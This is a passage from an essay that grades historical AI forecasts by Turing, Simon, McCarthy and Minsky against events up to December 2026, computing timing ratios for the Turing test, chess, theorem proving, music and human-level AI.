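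On the lenient reading, under which one contest with thirty judges is enough, the forecast came true in 2014, after 64 years instead of 50, a ratio of 1.28. On the strict reading, which requires the three-player game and a larger group of ordinary interrogators, it came true in 2025, after 75 years, a ratio of 1.5. The base-2 log errors are 0.36 and 0.58, both less than one doubling. The choice of reading matters more under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, which extends the deadline from 50 years to 65, or 2015. The Royal Society contest came one year before that deadline, and Jones and Bergen's test came ten years after it.

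Changing the format can still change the result. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), several people and several AI agents talked together, and the human evaluators were right 72.1% of the time, just above Turing's 70% limit. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Listeners judged the best system in English to be human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. Neither result changes the grade, because Turing's game has one machine and one person, and he specified typed answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

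### What a pass shows

Turing hoped that success in the game would be a reason to say that a machine thinks. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, stresses that Turing offered a criterion, not a definition. Passing may be sufficient for thinking, but it isn't necessary, because a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed the game.

The forecast sets a lower standard than the criterion. The criterion compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so a grader would also have to run the man–woman game to measure how often interrogators get it wrong. Turing's sample dialogue is also more demanding than most five-minute chats. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. When the interrogator proposes "a winter's day" instead and brings up Mr Pickwick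 and Christmas, the witness replies that a winter's day means a typical one. Keeping this up requires knowledge of metre, Dickens and what people find flattering, but a chatbot can get through five minutes of small talk without it.

Jones and Bergen's scores give a more direct reason for doubt. GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer code, did slightly worse than ELIZA, a 1960s program that only rearranges its user's words. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it what kind of person to be, which changed its manner but not its knowledge. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and says the models won by making the mistakes a person would make. The 73% even suggests that interrogators noticed a difference between the two witnesses but misinterpreted it, since they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed their answers.

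Shannon and McCarthy raised an older objection in 1956, that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous dictionary of prepared responses. Such a machine would not be thinking in any ordinary sense. Copeland answers that nobody could build or search a table that large in a reasonable time, and Turing himself said in 1952 that time was the real technical difficulty. I don't think that answer works for the scores above, because they come from machines that exist.

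*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defends Turing on different grounds. He described several variants of the game in one paper, which suggests that he meant it to illustrate a larger argument, not to test real programs. Practical contests became common only in the 1990s. On this view, a disappointing pass counts against the contests more than against Turing. But he did include a number, a time limit and a date in his illustration, and those can still be graded.

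### Talk of machines thinking

Turing's prediction about opinion failed at its deadline, because anyone who said in 2000 that machines think could expect an argument. Philosophers were still debating the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese gives sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The physicist Roger Penrose had published two books in the previous eleven years arguing that minds do something no computer can. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges doubted on his website, The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that anyone had made real progress towards actual AI.

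People did say that a slow computer was "thinking", and nobody corrected them. That satisfies the part of Turing's prediction about the "use of words", but he also predicted a change in "general educated opinion". That change was still incomplete in 2026, when even researchers whose programs had passed the test said the test measured something other than intelligence. The prediction is therefore open, with a ratio of at least 76/50, or 1.52. This grade is less secure than the others because it should be based on a survey of educated people, and it isn't.

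### The 1952 broadcast

On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing archive's record of the script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January. No recording survives, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot worked from the BBC's scripts for *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. She reports that Newman raised the case of a machine facing the test with "no questions barred", and that Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before one stood any chance. The speakers were reading prepared remarks, so the figure was probably not a slip of the tongue.

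The two dates are consistent because they apply to different tests. In 1950 Turing gave the interrogator five minutes and required the machine to win 30% of the games. In 1952 he was answering a question about unrestricted interrogation. Copeland takes Turing to mean that a program would fool 30% of judges in short conversations by 2000, and that none would pass the actual test until 2050 at the earliest. Counting 100 years from the 1952 broadcast gives 2052.

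He may also have become more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the *Mind* paper had made him "excessively cautious". In a BBC talk in May 1951, he still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was replying. He set no five-minute limit there, so the remark doesn't quite match either of the other two predictions. The difference between the tests explains most of the gap between 2000 and 2052, but perhaps not all.

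The closest thing to an unrestricted test so far took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, on any subject and with no time limit, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. So that their own skill would not affect the result, the researchers gave the model the same instructions as the human players and had it write its own role prompt. They had predicted that it would fail, since Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is what guessing would produce. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, judges would be right about 68% of the time.

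On a lenient reading, this refutes the 1952 prediction. A machine stood a chance after 74 years, so the ratio is at most 74/100, or 0.74, and Turing was too pessimistic. A stricter reader can object that the interrogation was mild, since the judges asked only about five questions each despite the long sessions. They also relied heavily on slang and typing errors as signs of a human, and did worse than chance when they did. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better, though the sample was too small to be sure. The Finnish panel was suitable in one respect, because Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. If the test has to involve sustained and searching questions, the prediction is still open and will fail only if a machine passes such a test before 2052.

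| Prediction | Reading | Event | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute test (1950) | Lenient | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 50 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Five-minute test (1950) | Strict | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, 2025 | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Machines accepted as thinking (1950) | Both | None by December 2026 | 50 | At least 76 | At least 1.52 |
| No questions barred (1952) | Lenient | ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland, 2026 | At least 100 | 74 | At most 0.74 |
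| No questions barred (1952) | Strict | None by December 2026 | At least 100 | At least 74 | Not yet known |

Programs progressed from convincing five-minute conversations to longer ones much faster than Turing thought they would. He expected a gap of about half a century between the easy test and the hard one. On the lenient readings, the gap was twelve years. Comparing the strict date for the five-minute test with the Finnish result gives a gap of one year.

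### Machines that outstrip people

Turing gave no usable date for his boldest remarks. In his talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed digital computer "will behave like a brain". Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, notes that Turing did not claim this for the computers of the day. Most of the other scientists who gave BBC talks on computers at the time thought such comparisons misleading, arguing that a programmer has to work out every step in advance. Turing replied that people can give a machine its orders without knowing what the consequences will be.

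In the same talk he raised the possibility that machines would become more intelligent than people, and said that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. That period runs to 2951, so the prediction could hardly fail. He went further in a lecture of the same year, *Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory*, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. This is a scenario, not a dated prediction, because he gave no number of years and a grader would first have to decide when machine thinking began.

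The 1950 paper also contains undated claims. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and in 1948 he had listed five fields for them to try. He also wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs and predict the effects of changing its own structure, and called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

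## Simon's ten-year and twenty-year predictions

Simon set much shorter deadlines than Turing. On November 14, 1957, he told the operations researchers in Pittsburgh that four things would happen within ten years, and in 1960 he wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. He later maintained that three of the four ten-year predictions had come true on time, but their published wording does not support that claim for any of the three.

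### The talk and its evidence

The talk was about management. Operations research had dealt mostly with well-structured problems, which a researcher can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. An executive who drafts a sick-leave policy is searching for words, and has no formula for telling a good policy from a bad one. Simon argued that programs using heuristics had begun to open up such ill-structured problems, and he offered four predictions to show how quickly he expected the work to advance. Within ten years:

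- A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of ...".

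Many reprints cut off the last prediction after "qualitative statements", which makes it nearly meaningless. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it in full in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

Simon had better evidence for some of these predictions than for others. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, although Whitehead and Russell had already proved them all. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his autobiography, Simon told Bertrand Russell in a letter that the program's solutions involved genuine "discovery". Eight weeks before the talk, Russell (1957) replied to another letter and said he was delighted at "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". For the psychology prediction, Simon and Newell were already using the program to predict how people behave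 when they solve problems. For the music prediction, one "competent judge" had told Simon that the ILLIAC's compositions were aesthetically interesting.

The chess prediction had the least evidence behind it, since the programs of 1957 played only rudimentary chess. Hans Berliner, who later became world correspondence chess champion and wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, recalled his reaction in *A Life's Appraisal*. He had read about the RAND program and laughed, because he saw nothing resembling the play of even a master. The program had never entered a tournament. Berliner wrote this decades later and misdated the speech to 1956, but his low opinion of the program agrees with its results.

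### Chess

On May 11, 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. On the lenient reading, this win fulfilled the prediction after 40 years instead of 10, a timing ratio of 4.

Winning the match did not make Deep Blue champion, however, because no title was at stake. In an October mailing-list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds of a real championship, because its builders had designed it to beat one man. He was wrong to call Kasparov the champion of FIDE, the international chess federation, since Kasparov had broken with FIDE in 1993 and Anatoly Karpov held its title. But his main objection is reasonable, because six games against one opponent are a small sample and IBM retired the machine without letting anyone else play it in a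 match. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the team told Scientific American that it had been allowed to patch holes in the program but had not done so.

A strict criterion should therefore require more than one narrow win by a specially prepared machine. It should not require the official title, because Simon made an exception for rules that bar computers from competing. Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two in December 2006. If that match meets the criterion, the prediction took 49 years to come true instead of ten, a ratio of 4.9.

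Simon gave his explanation for the delay in a June 1994 interview with Doug Stewart of the magazine *Omni*. He said he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess because the field was so exciting, but there wasn't one. He was partly right. Programmers wrote several chess programs between 1957 and 1959, then did little until a new one appeared at MIT in 1962. It sometimes did well against good players, but only when they gave it a large advantage, such as starting without their queen. In 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, which played at roughly the level of an ordinary club player, became the first to beat a person in a tournament.

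More programmers would probably have narrowed that gap without closing it. Deep Blue won through sheer speed, which no budget in 1967 could have bought. The alternative was a program that played as people do, and Simon tried to build one. In the 1960s he and George Baylor wrote MATER, a program for positions where a player might force checkmate. It looked at no more than 100 possibilities and found most of the famous combinations it was tested on, some of them eight or so moves deep. Nobody managed to extend this method to the whole game. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, as saying that Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

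In the same interview, Simon admitted that a computer champion would take 40 years instead of 10. He said this three years before the match, so it was also a forecast, and he got the year right. But chess computers were already beating grandmasters, so this was far easier to predict than what he had forecast in 1957.

### An important new theorem

Simon told *Omni* that a computer had proved a significant theorem within the ten years, but he did not say which one. The best candidate may be a mid-1960s result about lattices, a type of ordered structure. A program called SAM, guided by its users, found a step that settled an open question. The result was new, but few mathematicians outside the specialty would have called it important.

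The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, was certainly important. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them. Counting this as the computer's theorem would give a ratio of 1.9. But Simon predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and Appel and Haken worked out the argument themselves, leaving the computer to check the cases.

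William McCune's program EQP is a much stronger candidate. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several good mathematicians tried to prove that they were and failed. In October 1996, at Argonne National Laboratory, EQP found a proof after about eight days of searching. People had posed the question and written the program, but nobody had supplied the argument. On a lenient reading, in which finding the proof counts as discovery, the prediction came true after 39 years instead of ten, a ratio of 3.9.

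Under the strict reading, the computer must find both the statement and its proof, and the statement must matter to mathematicians in general. Results from 2025 came close. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. The computer discovered a new fact, but it is a modest theorem because it saves only one multiplication.

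In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude met the strict reading of Simon's prediction. Anthropic's staff had asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It failed, but according to Anthropic it found and proved a different theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the conjecture. Claude also wrote the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem. It came 69 years after Simon's ten-year prediction, a ratio of 6.9.

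On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The theorem is clearly important, but the computer's share in it is harder to measure. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Riemann had supplied the statement 167 years earlier. Torres notes that most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single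 prompt, so many of them needed less guidance.

The August and November theorems both give a ratio of 6.9, so the choice between them does not affect the score. Forecasters of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the opposite mistake to Simon's and expected it too late. According to Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), a week before the announcement they still expected a proof in 2035.

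### Music

Simon insisted to *Omni* that his music prediction had come true and that there was nothing subjective about it. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the ILLIAC to compose the *Illiac Suite*, and Hiller later made the *Computer Cantata* with Robert Baker. Simon played recordings of both to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they told him they found the music aesthetically interesting. He added that he "didn't say it had to be great music".

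But in 1957 Simon had said that critics would accept the music as having "considerable aesthetic value". A piece can interest a musician without having much value, and a few acquaintances listening in private are not critics. Also, if he meant only aesthetic interest, he was predicting something that had already happened, since an audience first heard parts of the *Illiac Suite* in August 1956 and he mentioned a favourable opinion of the ILLIAC's music in the talk itself.

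The composer David Cope produced better evidence. His program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, broke a composer's works into fragments, analysed how they fitted together and assembled new pieces in the same style. In 1997 a pianist at the University of Oregon played an audience one piece by Bach, one by the program and one by Steve Larson, a music professor. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. If musically educated listeners can stand in for critics, the prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten, a ratio of 4. That grade is generous, because people may value a piece more when they believe it is by Bach than they would if they knew its origin.

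Since 2024 anyone has been able to type a description into a service such as Suno and get a finished song with vocals. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. That chart ranks songs by sales, but Simon's criterion was the judgement of critics. On a strict reading, his prediction requires critics to broadly agree that a body of music has considerable value, even though they know a computer wrote it. They had not agreed on this by December 2026, so the prediction is open, with a ratio of at least 6.9. A survey of critics would settle this better than any chart, and it might find more acceptance than their public comments suggest.

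Simon was right that the standard should not be set too high. He complained that people respond to creative programs by asking "can you do Mozart?", and pointed out that most human composers would fail that test too.

### Psychology

The psychology prediction was partly about the forecasters' own work. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon said that a theory of problem solving must predict how well someone will do on a given task and explain which mental processes they use. A program can do both, because a researcher can run it on the task and compare its steps with what people report when they think aloud.

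Few psychologists worked this way by 1967. There seems to be no count of theories from that year, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where such work should have been common because George Miller, a leading supporter of the new psychology, had co-founded it. They found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the 1960s, and the center had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. One reason was that the center's computer needed so much debugging and maintenance, which took up 56 of the 83 hours it was used in an average week in 1965–66.

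Psychologists at Simon's own university were not much more receptive. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he and Newell had tried to recruit the younger ones, but most "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared". In 1973, six years after the deadline, Newell complained that psychologists still based their explanations on opposites such as nature and nurture, or conscious and unconscious. Such explanations are neither programs nor statements about programs. Yet in 1994 Simon counted the prediction as a success, conceding only that one could "quibble about the word *most*".

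Psychologists came to accept the approach after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. On a lenient reading, "theories in psychology" means theories of thinking and memory, and any theory that describes the mind as processing information counts. By that standard, the prediction came true at some point between about 1980 and 1990, which gives a ratio between 2.3 and 3.3. On the strict reading, the prediction has not come true, because it requires most theories across all of psychology, including social and clinical psychology, to be programs or claims about programs.

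| Prediction (1957, ten years) | Reading | Event | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Lenient | Deep Blue, 1997 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Chess champion | Strict | Deep Fritz, 2006 | 49 | 4.9 | 2.29 |
| Important new theorem | Lenient | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 39 | 3.9 | 1.96 |
| Important new theorem | Strict | Claude's theorem on zeta zeros, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 | 2.79 |
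| Music critics value | Lenient | Cope's program in Oregon, 1997 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Music critics value | Strict | None by December 2026 | At least 69 | At least 6.9 | At least 2.79 |
| Psychology as programs | Lenient | Theories of thinking, about 1980–1990 | 23–33 | 2.3–3.3 | 1.2–1.72 |
| Psychology as programs | Strict | None by December 2026 | At least 69 | At least 6.9 | At least 2.79 |

Even the lenient psychology date is well past 1970, the latest year that Fye and colleagues' 30% rule would allow.

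### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman worked at RAND, as Newell did, and had invented dynamic programming, a method for solving a problem by breaking it into a sequence of smaller ones. His reply reached the journal on March 20, 1958. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens with sarcastic advice for anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." Bellman called this the Principle of Optimism. By this principle, an optimist who is wrong has at least inspired people, while someone who says a thing cannot be done may be embarrassed when it happens.

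Bellman also thought it irresponsible of Simon to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the words meant when applied to a machine. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

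The outcome supports Bellman on the dates. His complaint about language was also sound, because the grades depend on how strictly one reads "discover", "important" and "considerable". If Simon and Newell had said in 1958 what would count as a computer discovering a theorem, Simon could not have claimed such a discovery in 1994 without naming the theorem. But their reply commits them to a demanding standard. If a machine "creates" in exactly the sense that a person does, a private hearing of the *Illiac Suite* is weak evidence that the prediction came true.

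### Simon's defence

Simon joked in his 1998 email to Rapaport that "some people never seem to learn", but did not say what made the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". His other remarks suggest three possible reasons.

Simon may have meant that most of the predictions came true on time, as he had told *Omni*. He counted all of them except chess. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a blog post on defence management, concluded instead that only the chess prediction had come true at all. They could disagree so completely because chess is the only one of the four that can be judged simply by who wins. Simon set the criteria for the other three himself, decades later, and made them easy to meet. He also remembered his forecast as milder than it was, recalling "considerable aesthetic value" as "aesthetic interest".

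A better defence is that he foresaw the right events and only the timing was wrong. That works for chess and theorems. Most people in 1957 would have doubted that a computer could ever do either, and computers now do both better than Simon promised. It works less well for psychology, where his approach became influential but never took over the subject. It also leaves out the ten-year deadline, which appears in all four predictions and made them remarkable.

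Simon gave Berliner a different justification. Whenever Berliner raised the chess prediction, Simon said that such statements were important for science because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. If so, the predictions were partly meant as encouragement, and a scientist might reasonably make them without believing the date. But Simon told *Omni* that he missed the chess date because the expected surge of effort never came, which conflicts with the claim that the prediction galvanised the field. It did influence Simon's own students. Baylor recalled that Simon, who was "stuck with his prediction", would have preferred him to keep working on chess.

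### "Any work that a man can do"

The 1957 talk also contained a broader claim, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This claim has no timing ratio because it set no deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which set a deadline of 1980. Many writers date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared again in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

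Taken alone, the sentence means that machines would be able to do every job, manual or mental. Nothing close to that existed in 1980. In December 2026 there were still many kinds of physical work that no machine could do, so the prediction had not come true after 66 years, and the ratio is at least 66/20, or 3.3. If the prediction is narrowed to intellectual work and the best current models qualify, which researchers dispute, then 3.3 is the final ratio rather than a minimum.

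In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Simon considered which jobs people would still have in 1980. He relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the tasks where their lead is greatest or their disadvantage smallest. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices an hour or dig two metres of trench, while a person can process 10 invoices or dig one metre. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 invoices for each metre it digs, while a person gives up only 10. An employer with a limited number of machines should therefore put them on invoices and pay people to dig. Simon concluded that people would keep various kinds of work, including some manual jobs and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face.

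Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. But Simon expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations, which rules out the popular interpretation that he expected machines to take everyone's job by 1980. His cautious forecast was about right, though "somewhat" is so vague that the forecast was hard to get wrong.

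The passage does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. He separated technical ability from economics, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". In the example, the machine could dig the trench, but a person digs it because the machine has more valuable work to do. At most, the context allows a slightly easier test, in which a different specialised machine could do each job, perhaps at a price no employer would pay. Machines were far from passing even that test in 1980.

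Simon's remarks three years after the deadline confirm this. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in New York in which Simon said that any revolution in robotics was "still to come". He said that machines that could look around a room and count the people in it were at or beyond the frontier of research, and that robots needed better hands to pick up an egg without breaking it. He also said that the rate of change in robotics had "been exaggerated a little bit", but did not mention his own forecast. The capability claim therefore gets the same grade in context as it does alone, a ratio of at least 3.3, or a log error of at least 1.72.

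## McCarthy's and Minsky's predictions of human-level machines

McCarthy and Minsky made their first prediction together in August 1955, when they and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College. Both men expected rapid progress in the 1960s. By about 1980, neither would be more precise than saying that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

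### The Dartmouth summer

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men. The study would start from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The participants would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

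The four proposers predicted only that "a significant advance" was possible on one or more of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer. They set no date for a finished machine. They admitted that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

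The summer did not go as planned. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the foundation gave $7,500, half of what they had asked for, and that most people had already made summer plans when the money came through. Some invitees never came, and most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. He remembered "no real joint work" and called the direct scientific result "meager". Newell and Simon stayed for only a few days and presented the Logic Theorist, which they had designed before they arrived.

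Two ideas from the summer did lead to later work. Minsky suggested that a geometry program should try to prove only statements that looked true in a diagram, and Herbert Gelernter at IBM had built such a program by 1959. McCarthy borrowed the idea of storing data as lists from Newell, Shaw and Simon, and by 1958 he had turned it into Lisp.

In *AI prediction case study 1*, an early version of their 2014 paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed the proposal as a careful reader should have in 1955. They called it well organised and not obviously overconfident. The proposers had often solved hard technical problems by building a simple model and then improving it, and they assumed this would work again. Nobody yet had grounds to suspect that parsing English was much harder than the mathematics computers already did. But a critic could have pointed out that the IBM 701 had only 73,728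 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

They judged the predictions "very wrong", because every task on the list proved much harder than the proposers had claimed. The main lesson they drew was that understanding a concept informally and capturing part of it in a formal model doesn't mean the rest will follow. The Dartmouth group had wrongly concluded that it would for ideas such as abstraction.

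That verdict is too harsh given the proposal's wording. McCarthy and his colleagues promised only an advance on one of its problems, and only if the group worked together all summer, which it never did. A strict grader should therefore record the plan as untested, but a lenient one could count Lisp and the geometry program as a significant advance that began that summer, though neither existed by the end of it.

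The verdict fits McCarthy's private hopes better. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a note from October 2006, he wrote that his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI was not realized". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he called the idea of substantial progress in one summer "very much over optimistic". He gave two different main reasons for the disappointment in 2006. In the note, he blamed the participants, who all had their own research agendas. At a conference that year, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he said the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought". More money and an earlier start might have solved the first problem but would have done little about the difficulty of AI.

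### Whether human-level AI exists in December 2026

Most of McCarthy's and Minsky's later predictions are about machines with general intelligence, so a grader has to decide whether the models of 2026 have it.

People who say yes emphasise breadth. One model can draft a contract, translate a letter, write a program and explain a proof without being rebuilt for each task. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the best language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that people now recognise as an early general-purpose computer despite its many faults. They expected people to look back on these models in the same way. Since then, Claude has found and proved a new theorem, and interrogators have taken other models for human. The company blog Dejan goes through the aims of 1955 one at a time and, under self-improvement, cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of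 the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026.

People who say no emphasise reliability and independence. Writing most of a company's code is different from running its engineering department, because people still decide what to build and answer for the result. Likewise, Alpöge guided Claude's search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics also doubt that models learn from experience the way an employee does over months in a job. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten groups of mental abilities taken from psychology. GPT-5 reached 57% of the level of a well-educated adult and scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Later models are much stronger, but a high average can hide a missing ability that most jobs need.

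Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare the machine with. No person can practise law, speak forty languages and do research in number theory, so a model that does all three passably has a wider range than any individual. But an ordinary office worker can take over an unfamiliar job, learn its unwritten rules and be trusted with it a year later. "Human-level" can mean either standard, and none of the founders specified one.

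The two readings used here follow from that:

- **Lenient:** one system does most kinds of intellectual task at least as well as a typical educated adult, when a person sets the task. The best models of 2026 meet this standard.
- **Strict:** one system does about the full range of intellectual work, including long jobs with little supervision, as dependably as a competent employee. No system had met this standard by December 2026.

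A prediction that names manual tasks is open on both readings, because no machine can yet do the full range of physical work. There is no obvious date when models met the lenient standard. This report uses 2026 because the case is much clearer then than in 2023, the year some people would choose. For a prediction made in the 1960s, using 2023 instead would lower the timing ratio by only about 5%.

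### Minsky's forecasts of 1961 and 1967

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (January 1961), Minsky wrote that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and might dominate, but he declined to guess what the future would bring. He was less reserved in another remark that year, which Muehlhauser quotes: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Minsky added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

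Minsky was 33 and could expect to live about 40 more years. He lived another 55, until January 2016, and no machine had surpassed people in general intelligence by then. On the strict reading, none has since, and surpassing people is a higher standard than equalling them. The ratio is at least 65/40, or 1.6, if the deadline is 40 years, and at least 65/55, or 1.2, if it is the 55 years he had left. Because he said "may", the remark belongs on the list of hedged statements and doesn't count toward his main score.

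Minsky also made some wagers in 1961, at a panel discussion with John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had given no dates, so his bets have no timing ratio. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

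One of his undated predictions was plainly wrong. In a footnote to the January paper, he expected that brain-like networks with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with more deliberately designed programs. The strongest problem-solvers of 2026 are neural networks that acquired most of their abilities through training. They are much larger and more carefully engineered than the nets he had in mind, but far closer to those nets than to the heuristic programs he preferred. So he might have been right about a date while expecting a very different machine.

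Minsky's clearest dated prediction is in his 1967 textbook, *Computation*. He was convinced that within a generation machines would master all but a "few compartments of intellect", and that the AI problem would be "substantially solved". In the preface, he was more guarded about the near future, saying that nobody could yet give a systematic account of what computers can and cannot do because the methods were changing too quickly. He nevertheless saw no reason to suppose that machines have "any limitations not shared by man".

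If a generation is 20 to 35 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 2002. Machines of that period could not hold a conversation, summarise an article or describe a photograph. The words "few" and "substantially" allow exceptions, and "intellect" excludes manual work, so the lenient reading is a natural one. The lenient reading gives 59 years and a ratio of 1.7 (59/35) to 2.95 (59/20). On the strict reading, these figures are minimums.

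### The summer vision project

In July 1966 Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert proposed in a memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, that MIT's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects and background, describe the shapes, and eventually name the objects by comparing them with a stored vocabulary. Papert assigned the work to a group and set a more limited goal than in the popular version of the story, in which Minsky gave an undergraduate one summer to solve computer vision.

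The plan still implied a forecast, that a program might name everyday objects by the end of August. Programs could do this reliably with ordinary photographs only in the 2010s. If the date is 2012, the work took 46 years instead of two months:

timing ratio = 46 / (2/12) = 276

That is a log error of 8.1, large enough to outweigh everything else Minsky said. A summer work plan is also weak evidence of what anyone expected, because a supervisor may list more than the students can finish so that they don't run out of work. The project is better left out of Minsky's score, though it suggests that his laboratory did not regard naming objects as a problem for the next generation.

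### The *Life* quotation

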